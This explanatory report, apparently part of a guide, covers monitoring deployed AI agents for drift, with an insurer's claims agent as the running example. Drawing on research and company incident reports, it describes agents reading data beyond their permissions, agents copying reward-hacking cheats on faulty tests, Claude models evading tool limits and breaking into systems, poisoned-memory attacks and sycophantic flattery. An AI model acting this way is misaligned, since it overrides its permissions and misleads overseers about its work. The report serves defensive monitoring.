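The insurer must also review claims in the top confidence band. If the agent passes the new forgeries with 97% confidence, a review limited to low-confidence claims would find none of them. The top band also contains most of the claims, so each bad claim found there adds 0.6 points to the estimate. A few more reviews in that band would be worthwhile.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

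People can review only a small share of claims, but an AI judge, a language model that marks another system's decisions, can review thousands. Its marks contain errors of their own. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two sources, using the human verdicts to correct the automatic ones. "Risk" here means the average error. For the insurer, the procedure would be:

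- measure the agent's error rate in the pilot and calculate an upper bound that allows for chance
- in each later period, have the judge mark a large number of decisions
- have people mark a small random sample, and have the judge mark the same sample
- add the gap between the human and automatic error rates in the small sample to the automatic error rate in the large one
- average these corrected estimates over all periods so far and calculate a lower bound on the true average
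- raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the pilot's upper bound plus a tolerance

Suppose the judge finds errors in 9% of 1,000 decisions. In a separate sample of 100, people find errors in 11% and the judge in 8%. The judge's rate is 3 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 9% plus 3 points, or 12%. This estimate varies less than the people's 11% alone, as long as the judge and the people tend to find errors in the same decisions.

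Like the always-valid tests described earlier, the lower bound remains valid over repeated checks, so the insurer can look at it each week. The guarantee does not depend on how good the judge is.

A poor judge can slow the monitor down, so the method multiplies both of the judge's error rates by a weight, *η*. Setting *η* = 1 gives the calculation above, while *η* = 0 counts only the human verdicts. The method sets the weight according to how closely the judge's marks followed people's in earlier periods. In tests on images, a poor judge with a fixed weight could make the monitor slower than using human labels alone. With the adjustable weight, the monitor performed about as well as it did with human labels alone.

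#### How much sooner does it raise an alarm?

In the language-model experiment, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from several benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question with its correct answer and 15 without. The researchers introduced harder questions from step 200, and the model's average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the labelled questions did so at about step 530. The combined monitor's delay after the error passed the limit was therefore about 220 steps instead of 250, which is 12% shorter.

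Better automatic judges saved more human labels. With adjustable weights, the alarm came at step 509 on average when Qwen2.5-VL-3B supplied the automatic answers and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. The delay with GPT-4.1 was still 170 steps, so automatic answers reduced the need for human labels by about a third at most.

A monitor that used no labels did worse. In a test on images that gradually became noisier, the error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the label-only monitor at about step 800, but the label-free monitor raised none. Like the label-free accuracy estimates discussed earlier, this monitor depends on assumptions about the model's scores that are hard to check.

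In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues mostly allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An insurer that wanted a lower risk would have to wait longer.

#### The weakness of a running average

The monitor tracks the average error rate since launch, so a long period of good decisions can hide a recent failure. After the new forgeries appear, the agent makes 96 errors a day, or 9.6%, compared with 5% in the pilot. If they appear after 40 good weeks and the insurer tolerates a rise of 1.5 points, the average takes another 20 weeks to pass 6.5%, and the lower bound takes even longer.

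glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a software library, shows a similar delay. It simulates a customer service assistant. Each week, an AI judge checks 100 of the assistant's answers and humans review 20 of those. The share of answers with invented facts starts at 28%, and the team wants to know if it passes 30%. The rate starts to climb after week 15, and the monitor raises an alarm in week 38. By then, according to the simulation's settings, the weekly rate had been above 30% for 20 weeks and had reached about 55%, though the tutorial describes the alarm as trustworthy and only somewhat delayed.

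Testing each week separately, the tutorial's alternative, raised four false alarms in a 50-week simulation without drift.

The insurer can reduce the delay by restarting the average every quarter and dividing its false alarm allowance between the quarters. It can also run a CUSUM on the human reviews of unflagged claims. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise in the miss rate from 1.1% to 6.3%, with an alarm level of 5, would need about 85 reviews after the change to raise an alarm, which is less than a week at 20 reviews a day. False alarms would come once in several thousand reviews. A small change would take much longer to detect.

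### When verdicts arrive late

Reviewers take longer to settle difficult claims, so the first results are not representative. Suppose that reviewers settle 60 of 100 sampled flags within a week and find 45 of them correct, a precision of 75%. The other 40 need phone calls and site visits, and only 8 are correct, so precision across the whole sample is 53%. After the first week, the insurer knows only that this figure lies between 45%, if none of the remaining flags is correct, and 85%, if all are.

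It should therefore group verdicts by the date of the agent's decision and wait until nearly all of a group's verdicts are in before comparing it with the pilot. For an earlier warning, it can compare the verdicts that arrive within a week of the decision with those that arrived within a week in the pilot.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their monitor with labels that arrived only at intervals. Between labels, the monitor uses a label-free bound. It still detected an image shift sooner than monitoring with human labels alone, but it relies more on the label-free method's assumptions as the gaps between labels grow.

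An ombudsman may overturn a reviewer's verdict months later, as in the burst-pipe claim. The insurer should record these reversals and use them to estimate how often its reviewers are wrong.

### Reviewers who know the agent's answer

Reviewers who see the agent's recommendation tend to agree with it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotes from community discussions by theme. When annotators worked alone, their majority verdicts included 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested, compared with between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions first. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this.

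GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 when measured against the labels of people who had worked alone to 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The improvement was false, because GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases. The annotators were crowdworkers and the themes were open to interpretation, so claims handlers with clear policy rules may be less influenced by an AI's suggestions.

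Expertise does not remove the effect, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. After a first set in which every suggestion was right, the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is unusually often.

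In the hidden failure, such influence could conceal the evidence. If reviewers who see "pay, 97% confidence" overlook half of the bad claims they would otherwise have found, they would find an average of 9 or 10 in a sample of 300 instead of 19. The count would then fall short of the insurer's alarm level of 10 about half the time.

The remedy is blind review, as in the pilot, with the score hidden too. But the agent sometimes finds evidence that a person would overlook, such as the invoice number in the burst-pipe claim. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) deals with this by revealing the model's output only after annotators have recorded their own judgement. In several cases, the model had picked up something they had missed. An insurer can do the same and keep both the reviewer's first verdict and any revised one.

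#### When bad claims are rare

People also miss things because they don't expect to find them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which observers missed about 10% of targets when these were common and 30% to 40% when they were rare. Most of this research concerns visual tasks such as checking baggage or medical images, but reviewers of unflagged claims are also looking for something rare, since only about one claim in 100 is bad.

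In the pilot, a shuffled queue of 100 flagged and 300 unflagged claims contains about 53 bad ones, or 13%. Mixing the claims also keeps reviewers from guessing what the agent decided. The insurer can also plant known bad claims, an approach that *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines for visual search. If reviewers catch 7 out of 10 planted claims, the 19 bad claims they found in the sample suggest about 27 were there. This correction assumes that the planted claims are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

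### When the review standard changes

Reviewers' standards can shift unintentionally. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, when targets are rare, people can become more reluctant or more willing to report them, and the direction can depend on whether they learn after each case if they were right. A reviewer who never gets feedback might therefore gradually start to object to claims that would have passed in the pilot.

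The insurer can detect a change in the reviewers' standard by having current reviewers mark old cases again. It takes the 300 unflagged claims that people reviewed in the pilot, removes the old verdicts and mixes the claims into the current queue. If reviewers again find about 3 bad claims, their standard has probably held and a rise to 19 in the current sample is real. If they now find 18 among the old claims, stricter reviewing explains nearly all of the rise. Reviewers who remember a claim should pass it to a colleague.

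Some changes in the standard are deliberate. When the insurer stops covering slow leaks, it should have people re-mark the reference set under the new rules, then judge both the agent's old and current decisions by those rules.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix maintains a standard for both human raters and AI judges. The judges check short texts that explain why Netflix recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts, including some that the judges rejected, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The judges must score no more than two standard deviations below the average individual rater. When reviewers notice a recurring problem that the guidelines don't cover, experts revise the guidelines for both raters and judges.

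Tying the limit to human disagreement is sensible, because a week of difficult texts won't cause an alarm if people struggle with them too. But with only three raters, one careless rater can make the limit very loose. The judge needs 88% if the raters score 90%, 92% and 94%, but only 72% if they score 80%, 92% and 98%. During a five-week test, the judges stayed within the limit on every measure, so Netflix has not yet had to use its procedure for correcting them in production.

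### When the AI judge changes

An AI judge can drift for the same reasons as the agent it evaluates. *PromptOps* (2026) adds that a judge can stop agreeing with people even when only the cases have changed, and that a prompt edit that corrects known mistakes can cause new ones elsewhere.

In Li's comparison of monitoring methods, an AI judge kept rescoring a fixed set of answers to help distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product. Because the answers stay the same, any shift in their scores must come from the judge. If the product monitor also raises an alarm, that alarm is attributed to the judge if the fixed-set scores shift before it or soon after.

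The judge has to re-mark the fixed answers often enough for the design to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product. In one simulation, Li made the judge suddenly harsher. With 200 fixed answers and one re-marked after every fifth new case, the design correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. With 50 fixed answers and one re-marked after every twentieth case, it wrongly identified the product in 48 of the 60, because the false alarm about the product came first. After such an alarm, an insurer might withdraw an agent whose decisions had not got worse.

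The correction in prediction-powered monitoring offers some protection against this problem. It compares the judge with human reviewers again in every period, so if a new judge is 3 points harsher, the correction is also 3 points larger. This works only if the same version of the judge marks both the large and the small sample. The correction can't protect against a change in the human reviewers, because the method treats their verdicts as the truth.

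If the comparison relies on the judge alone, the insurer should store the agent's past decisions and have the new judge mark them together with the current ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge marks both sets, unless the change consists entirely of things the judge can't detect. The new forgeries could be such a case, since a judge that reads the same invoices as the agent may miss them too.

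## Which changes in an agent's conduct do these measures miss?

Flag rates, confidence scores and reviewers' verdicts all concern the decision an agent reaches. Reviews can uncover errors that cancel out and leave the flag rate steady, but they can miss an agent that reaches the right decision in the wrong way, for example by reading records without permission. All three measures can also miss harmful acts that are unrelated to the decision or too rare to affect any rate.

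### The same verdict by a different route

Suppose the insurer updates the claims agent and reruns the burst-pipe claim:

| | Pilot | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Policy cover | Checks that the policy is in force | Skips the check |
| Search for earlier claims | Same address | Same address, plus the policyholder's health claims |
| Contact with outsiders | None | Emails the plumber |
| Recommendation | Hold the payment | Hold the payment |
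| Confidence score | 80% | 80% |
| Flag | Yes | Yes |

The flag rate, the distribution of scores and a count of changed decisions do not distinguish the two runs. A handler who phones the plumber will confirm both flags. But the second run intruded on the policyholder's privacy, and an agent that skips the cover check will eventually pay a claim on a lapsed policy.

A skipped cover check would show up only slowly in the flag rate. Suppose 1% of claims are on lapsed policies and the agent flags them only because of the cover check. If it stops checking, the flag rate falls from 8% to 7%, and the daily control chart with the narrow limits would take about 40 working days on average to raise an alarm. By contrast, the share of claims with a cover check would fall from 100% to zero on the first day.

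### Exceeding permissions

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that exceed their permissions without any attacker telling them to. They call this authorization drift, but they measured it within single runs, not as a change over time.

Each of the 648 tasks has a permitted way to finish the job and a tempting shortcut. In one, a user wants a summary of a quarterly financial report for the marketing team, and the agent comes across a reference to an upcoming board meeting. One model completed the task by summarising the report and sending it. Another also completed it, but read the confidential board minutes and added the budget plans to its summary.

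The researchers listed the forbidden tool calls for each task in advance and counted a run as exceeding its permissions if it contained any of them. They tested 13 models, including these five:

| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its permissions | Completed the task within its permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
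| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

The six models that completed more than 90% of the tasks exceeded their permissions in 43% to 61% of runs. They rarely needed to, since 86% of the tasks had at least one run in which a model finished the job within its permissions. The most common fault was reading data that the task didn't require.

These rates don't measure how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary work, because every task contained a temptation. The researchers also revised tasks that didn't tempt two trial models often enough. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has the highest rate in the table, which this selection may have inflated. A human audit of 20 tasks found that six had faults in their permitted route. None of the 13 models is among the strongest available in late 2026.

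The quality of the agent's work gave almost no hint that it had exceeded its permissions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of tasks overall and 93% in the runs where it kept to its permissions. An insurer that reviews only finished decisions would therefore have little chance of noticing the violations.

Cao and colleagues also asked why agents take forbidden steps. Three language models judged the first forbidden step in each of 600 runs, and by majority vote the step served the task in 97% of cases. The models agreed 92.4% of the time, but they would have agreed about 92% of the time if each had answered "yes" at random in 96% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.045 for this question and 0.085 for the reasons behind the failures. The models agreed on the general pattern, but not on which runs were exceptions or what had gone wrong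 in them. An insurer can reliably count forbidden tool calls with a fixed rule, but an AI judge isn't reliable enough to sort them by motive.

### Drift through stored memory

An agent's notes on past cases can also change how it works before they change what it decides. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, measure the two effects separately:

- restore the agent to the moment before an action and let it continue with its memories as they are
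- restore it again, rewrite one memory to remove any suspicious instruction, and let it continue
- compare the two runs
- repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result

Action drift means that the memory changed the agent's next action, so that it used a different tool, different inputs or a different order of steps. Outcome drift means that rewriting the memory stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or let a failed task succeed.

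Suppose the claims agent has stored the note "returning customers always have valid cover". Because of the note, it skips the cover check it would otherwise run for these customers, which is action drift on every such claim. But nearly all of their policies are in force, so skipping the check seldom changes the decision, and the flag rate stays almost the same.

Replaying every action is too slow for live use, so the researchers trained a small model to predict the results from what is known before the agent acts. They also trained versions that each omitted one of the four labels (changed action, attack, violation and task success). Omitting the changed-action label hurt detection most on all three test collections, which suggests that actions carry information that outcomes lack.

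At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories, DriftGuard found between 48% and 73% of the memories that caused drift, depending on the collection and the agent. Claude Opus 5, the best alternative, found between 33% and 56%. Only 3% to 11% of the memories caused drift, so 12% to 46% of DriftGuard's alarms would be correct. If the claims agent handled 1,000 claims a day and consulted four memories for each, the insurer could expect up to 400 false alarms daily.

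DriftGuard automatically rewrites the suspicious memories instead of sending these alarms to people. This added about 1.5 seconds per task. In tests with three kinds of attack, the rewriting reduced the attacks' success rates from 20–77% to 3–6%, and the agents completed more of their tasks. When the researchers set the threshold so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory, task success collapsed.

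The evidence comes from memories that the researchers had deliberately poisoned, so it doesn't show whether DriftGuard would detect an honest but misleading note like the one about returning customers. Pan and colleagues also changed only one memory at a time, so their method can miss memories that cause harm only in combination.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can change one another's conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study reward hacking, which is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

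Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions and see whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Other models reacted differently. After one cheat was accepted, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

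Catching a cheat often failed to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. In another, telling agents in a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if the system hadn't yet accepted the cheat, but 82% of agents still cheated if the warning came afterwards.

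Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and programming against a faulty test is unlike most office work. But cheating has also spread without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes research agents whose false proofs spread through a shared library because the platform automatically added every proof that passed its check. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a message board, but notes that they probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the strength of the influence is unclear.

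#### What this means for baselines

A baseline from an agent working alone may not apply once it works with others. Suppose the insurer pilots one claims agent and then runs ten that share case notes, with the same model, prompt and tools. The software accepts a file if the box "cover checked" is ticked. One agent ticks it without checking, and the others learn from the notes that this works. If the insurer reran the reference set on a single agent without the notes, that agent would check the cover as before, so the rerun would miss the change.

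The insurer should therefore pilot the whole team with its shared notes, and set a new baseline whenever it changes what agents can see of each other's work. Starting each claim in a new conversation may also help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't.

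Faults that spread between agents come in clusters. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The average fault rate in a pilot with few faults is therefore a poor guide to how bad the worst week could be.

### Rare but serious acts

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

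Some of the cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and considers the behaviour much less severe than the four break-ins discussed below.

No flag rate would reveal acts like these. Suppose the claims agent sends a policyholder's file to a stranger once in every 10,000 claims. Even if it flagged every one of these claims by mistake, the flag rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. Reviewers who checked 100 random claims a day would find such a case about once every 100 working days, and only if they looked at the agent's emails.

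A clean pilot is weak evidence too. If an event never happens in *n* independent cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. For a pilot of 20,000 claims, that limit is about one in 6,700, so at 250,000 claims a year there could still be about 37 such emails annually.

The alternative is to search the full records, which takes far more work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts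 for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

For acts that would be serious even once, the insurer should use rules instead of rates. It can list what the agent must never do, such as emailing a file to an address outside the claim, and set the software to block those actions and raise an alarm at the first attempt. This only works for acts that somebody has thought of, so occasional searches of the full records are still worthwhile.

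### Measures based on the agent's actions

Four measures would cover much of what the flag rate leaves out, although each can also change for misleading reasons:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Misleading reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Share of claims on which the agent uses each tool, by claim type | A new version combines two searches into one |
| Order of steps | Share of recommended payments that follow a completed cover check | The software starts logging steps in a different order |
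| Permission refusals | Requests that the software refuses, per 1,000 claims | Somebody widens the agent's access, so refusals fall |
| Human overrides | Share of recommendations that handlers reverse | Tired handlers approve more by reflex |

The third measure, which tracks refused requests, is especially easy to misread. If the insurer mistakenly gives the agent access to health claims, refusals drop to zero just as the agent starts reading those claims. The log should therefore record the agent's permissions as well as its requests.

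The insurer should keep the four measures separate, because an average such as Rath's Agent Stability Index can hide a large change in one of them.

#### Do they give earlier warning?

The cover-check example suggests that an agent's tool calls can change before its decisions get worse, but the evidence so far is indirect. Cao and colleagues found that agents mostly read unnecessary data in the early and middle parts of a run and did unrequested extra work later. A check on data access could therefore stop an agent before it reaches its decision, but the researchers knew in advance which calls were forbidden. DriftGuard predicts harmful actions before they happen, but only in tests with poisoned memories. Neither study followed deployed agents to see whether their tool calls changed first.

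*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) tested a monitor on records of real programming sessions, comparing each user prompt with example sentences that describe good and bad working habits. The monitor's AUROC was 83% against a language model's labels. But it scores the user's prompts rather than the agent's actions, so the result doesn't show that action records give early warning.

The project's monitor often treated automatic system messages as user prompts and raised false alarms over technical words in them. Ignoring these messages cut false alarms by an estimated 80%.

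Action records also add to the false alarms that come from checking many measures at once. An agent with ten tools has ten calling rates and 90 ordered pairs of different tools. Checking all 100 would give about 68 false alarms a year on the same assumptions as before. Every planned update would add more, because new versions often use tools differently without making worse decisions.

The insurer should therefore reserve its few alarms for measures of whether the agent follows the insurer's own rules, such as the share of payments made without a cover check. A rule that the agent must always follow needs no statistical baseline, because even one violation is worth investigating.

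### AEBA, a draft standard for event records

Comparing actions across agents and suppliers would be easier if everyone recorded them in the same format. Sharif (2026) proposes one in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, an Internet-Draft. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The task force has not adopted this one. Its second version, published in August 2026, expires in February 2027.

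Under AEBA, every tool call, payment or delegation to another agent produces a record of the time, the agent's identity, the type of event and its details. Each record has a digital signature, a sequence number and a code calculated from the previous record, so deletions and alterations can be detected. Changes of model or software also produce signed records, which would make it easier for the claims insurer to tell a planned update from an unexplained change in behaviour.

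The draft requires a short-term and a long-term baseline, and recommends 24 hours for the first and 90 days for the second. Both cover how often events occur, the mix of event types, the number of different tools, the cost per task and how concentrated payments are among recipients. Each new event gets a deviation score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest deviation seen in the baseline period. Operators choose how to weight the score's components, so 0.7 from one system may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. The basic baseline doesn't include the order of steps, so operators have to cover that with separate rules. Human overrides also have no category of their own.

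The draft gives no test results on early warning or false alarms. Its worked example is an easy case: a shopping agent that normally makes payments of about $40 suddenly attempts repeated payments of $5,000 to a new recipient. Sharif acknowledges that AEBA can't detect an agent that is harmful from the start and never leaves its baseline. For example, if the claims agent had already skipped cover checks during the pilot, AEBA would treat this as normal.

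*AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) proposes a competing event format, intended to show which agent or earlier step caused a failure. An insurer needn't wait for either format to become a standard, because its own software can already log each tool call, its inputs, the permissions in force and whether the call succeeded.

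## What happened when the output of deployed systems shifted?

Hospitals and AI companies have published accounts of systems whose output shifted after launch. In the clearest case, the patients monitored by a sepsis-warning model changed, but in most of the others, the company had changed its own system.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if staff catch it early. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic, scores each hospital patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high enough. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted these alerts from November 2019 to April 2020. They allowed at most one alert per patient per day, so the share of patients with an alert is a daily flag rate. They lined up the hospitals by the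 week of their first COVID-19 case:

| Week | Patients | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35%, while daily alerts rose by 43%.

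Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That raises the share of patients with alerts even if the model scores each patient as before, but removing low-risk patients can't add alerts. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The rise from 14% to 21% required another 410 alerts a day, which must have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both.

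The study did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear how many alerts correctly flagged COVID-19 patients who were developing sepsis and how many came from loss of fit, with the model misclassifying other signs of COVID-19 as sepsis. Splitting the alerts by type of patient, as in the earlier decomposition by case mix, would have only partly answered this question.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. The pause was defensible even without accuracy figures. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and an overstretched ward may be unable to act on so many alerts even if they are correct. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had designed many of their responses to treat bacterial sepsis, and these may not suit patients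 with a virus.

A control chart might have given an earlier warning. In the eight weeks before the first case, the weekly share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%, which would put three-standard-deviation limits at roughly 7.7% and 10.3%. The share passed the upper limit one week after the first case, at 10.6%. The number of alerts was still normal then and would not have passed its limit until two weeks later. It makes sense to chart both, because a hospital that tracked only the share would have been puzzled by an alarm when nurses were seeing no more alerts than usual. Eight weeks give only rough limits, though, and the pooled figures hide differences between hospitals. The share rose at most of the larger ones, while the smaller ones varied.

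#### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each system, they chose the cut-off score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

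| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | False positive rate | Precision | Implied flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 82% | 17% | 13% | 19% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 85% | 12% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 90% | 6% | 25% | 8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 92% | 4% | 20% | 5% |

The last column is calculated from the flag-rate equation. At the same sensitivity everywhere, the model would flag 5% of visits at one system and 19% at another, so a baseline flag rate from one hospital is of little use at another. The cut-off scores also differed, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory.

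Michigan had the lowest precision of the four health systems because its false positive rate was four times MetroHealth's. This happened even though Michigan had more sepsis than Emory or MetroHealth, and precision usually rises with prevalence. The model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at the two systems with the most sepsis. Both are referral centres with more complicated patients, and more of their sepsis begins in hospital, where it is harder to predict. Four health systems are too few to tell which of these factors matters most.

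The new version outperformed the old one at every site but still produced many false alarms. Staff would need to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours cut that number substantially, but precision stayed low.

A model can also decline too slowly for nurses to complain. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), Guo, Pfohl and colleagues trained a sepsis model on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. Its AUROC fell by 9 points. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, that meant about one more missed case. The test used old records, but a hospital that never updated such a model could easily overlook a decline of this size.

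### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Worse answers to 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to as many as 16% in the worst hour | Fix released on September 4 |
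| Wrong server settings | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Change reversed on September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25–26 | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out | Changes reversed from September 4 |

Users noticed first and began to complain in early August. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and opened an investigation only late that month. On August 29, a routine change in how it spread requests across servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but the engineers did not immediately connect the jump to the change.

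Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company closed the incident on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began, according to its status page *Model output quality* (2025).

The first fault shows how an average can hide a problem. It affected few requests, but a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. In the claims example, a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect eight claims a day. Even if the agent flagged all eight, the flag rate would rise only from 8% to about 8.7%, an increase of less than one standard error. The insurer would do better to search its log for symptoms, such as foreign characters in a recommendation.

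Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters before each release and developed tests that better distinguish broken systems from working ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems and build tools to investigate complaints without compromising privacy.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could tell from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

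Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a split test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. User approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI initially attributed the problem to a combination of changes. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so the same preference for agreeable answers probably influenced both the model and the split test.

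OpenAI recognised the fault within about two days, while Anthropic took roughly a month to fix its first one. OpenAI had an easier job because it had released one update to everybody on a known date and could reverse it. Anthropic's faults affected different models and platforms at different times.

OpenAI afterwards committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the split test looks good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, offer users an optional trial phase and announce even small updates. An insurer could let an experienced claims handler delay a new version in the same way. If the handler can explain what seems wrong, reviewers can look for it in a sample of claims before anyone decides whether to release the version.

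### Complaints without a single cause

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a team that spent a week testing one possible cause after another. Neither the staff's own use of Codex nor the main product metrics had shown a decline.

The team found several small faults but no large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Usage had also changed. Users had connected more tools, and in a growing share of sessions the conversation got too long and Codex replaced it with a summary. Performance fell with each additional summary.

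Codex therefore seems to have been affected by both agent change and loss of fit, which a search for a single cause would have missed. The team removed the older hardware, improved the summaries and warned users that long conversations reduce accuracy. It also extended the feedback command so engineers could trace a complaint to the machine that handled the request. A claims handler's complaint would be similarly useful if it came with the claim number and the agent's full record.

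The Claude Code faults of spring 2026, described earlier, took longer to resolve. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and fixed the last fault on April 20. It reported that neither its employees' use of Claude Code nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug that erased the model's reasoning, and Anthropic took over a week to find its cause.

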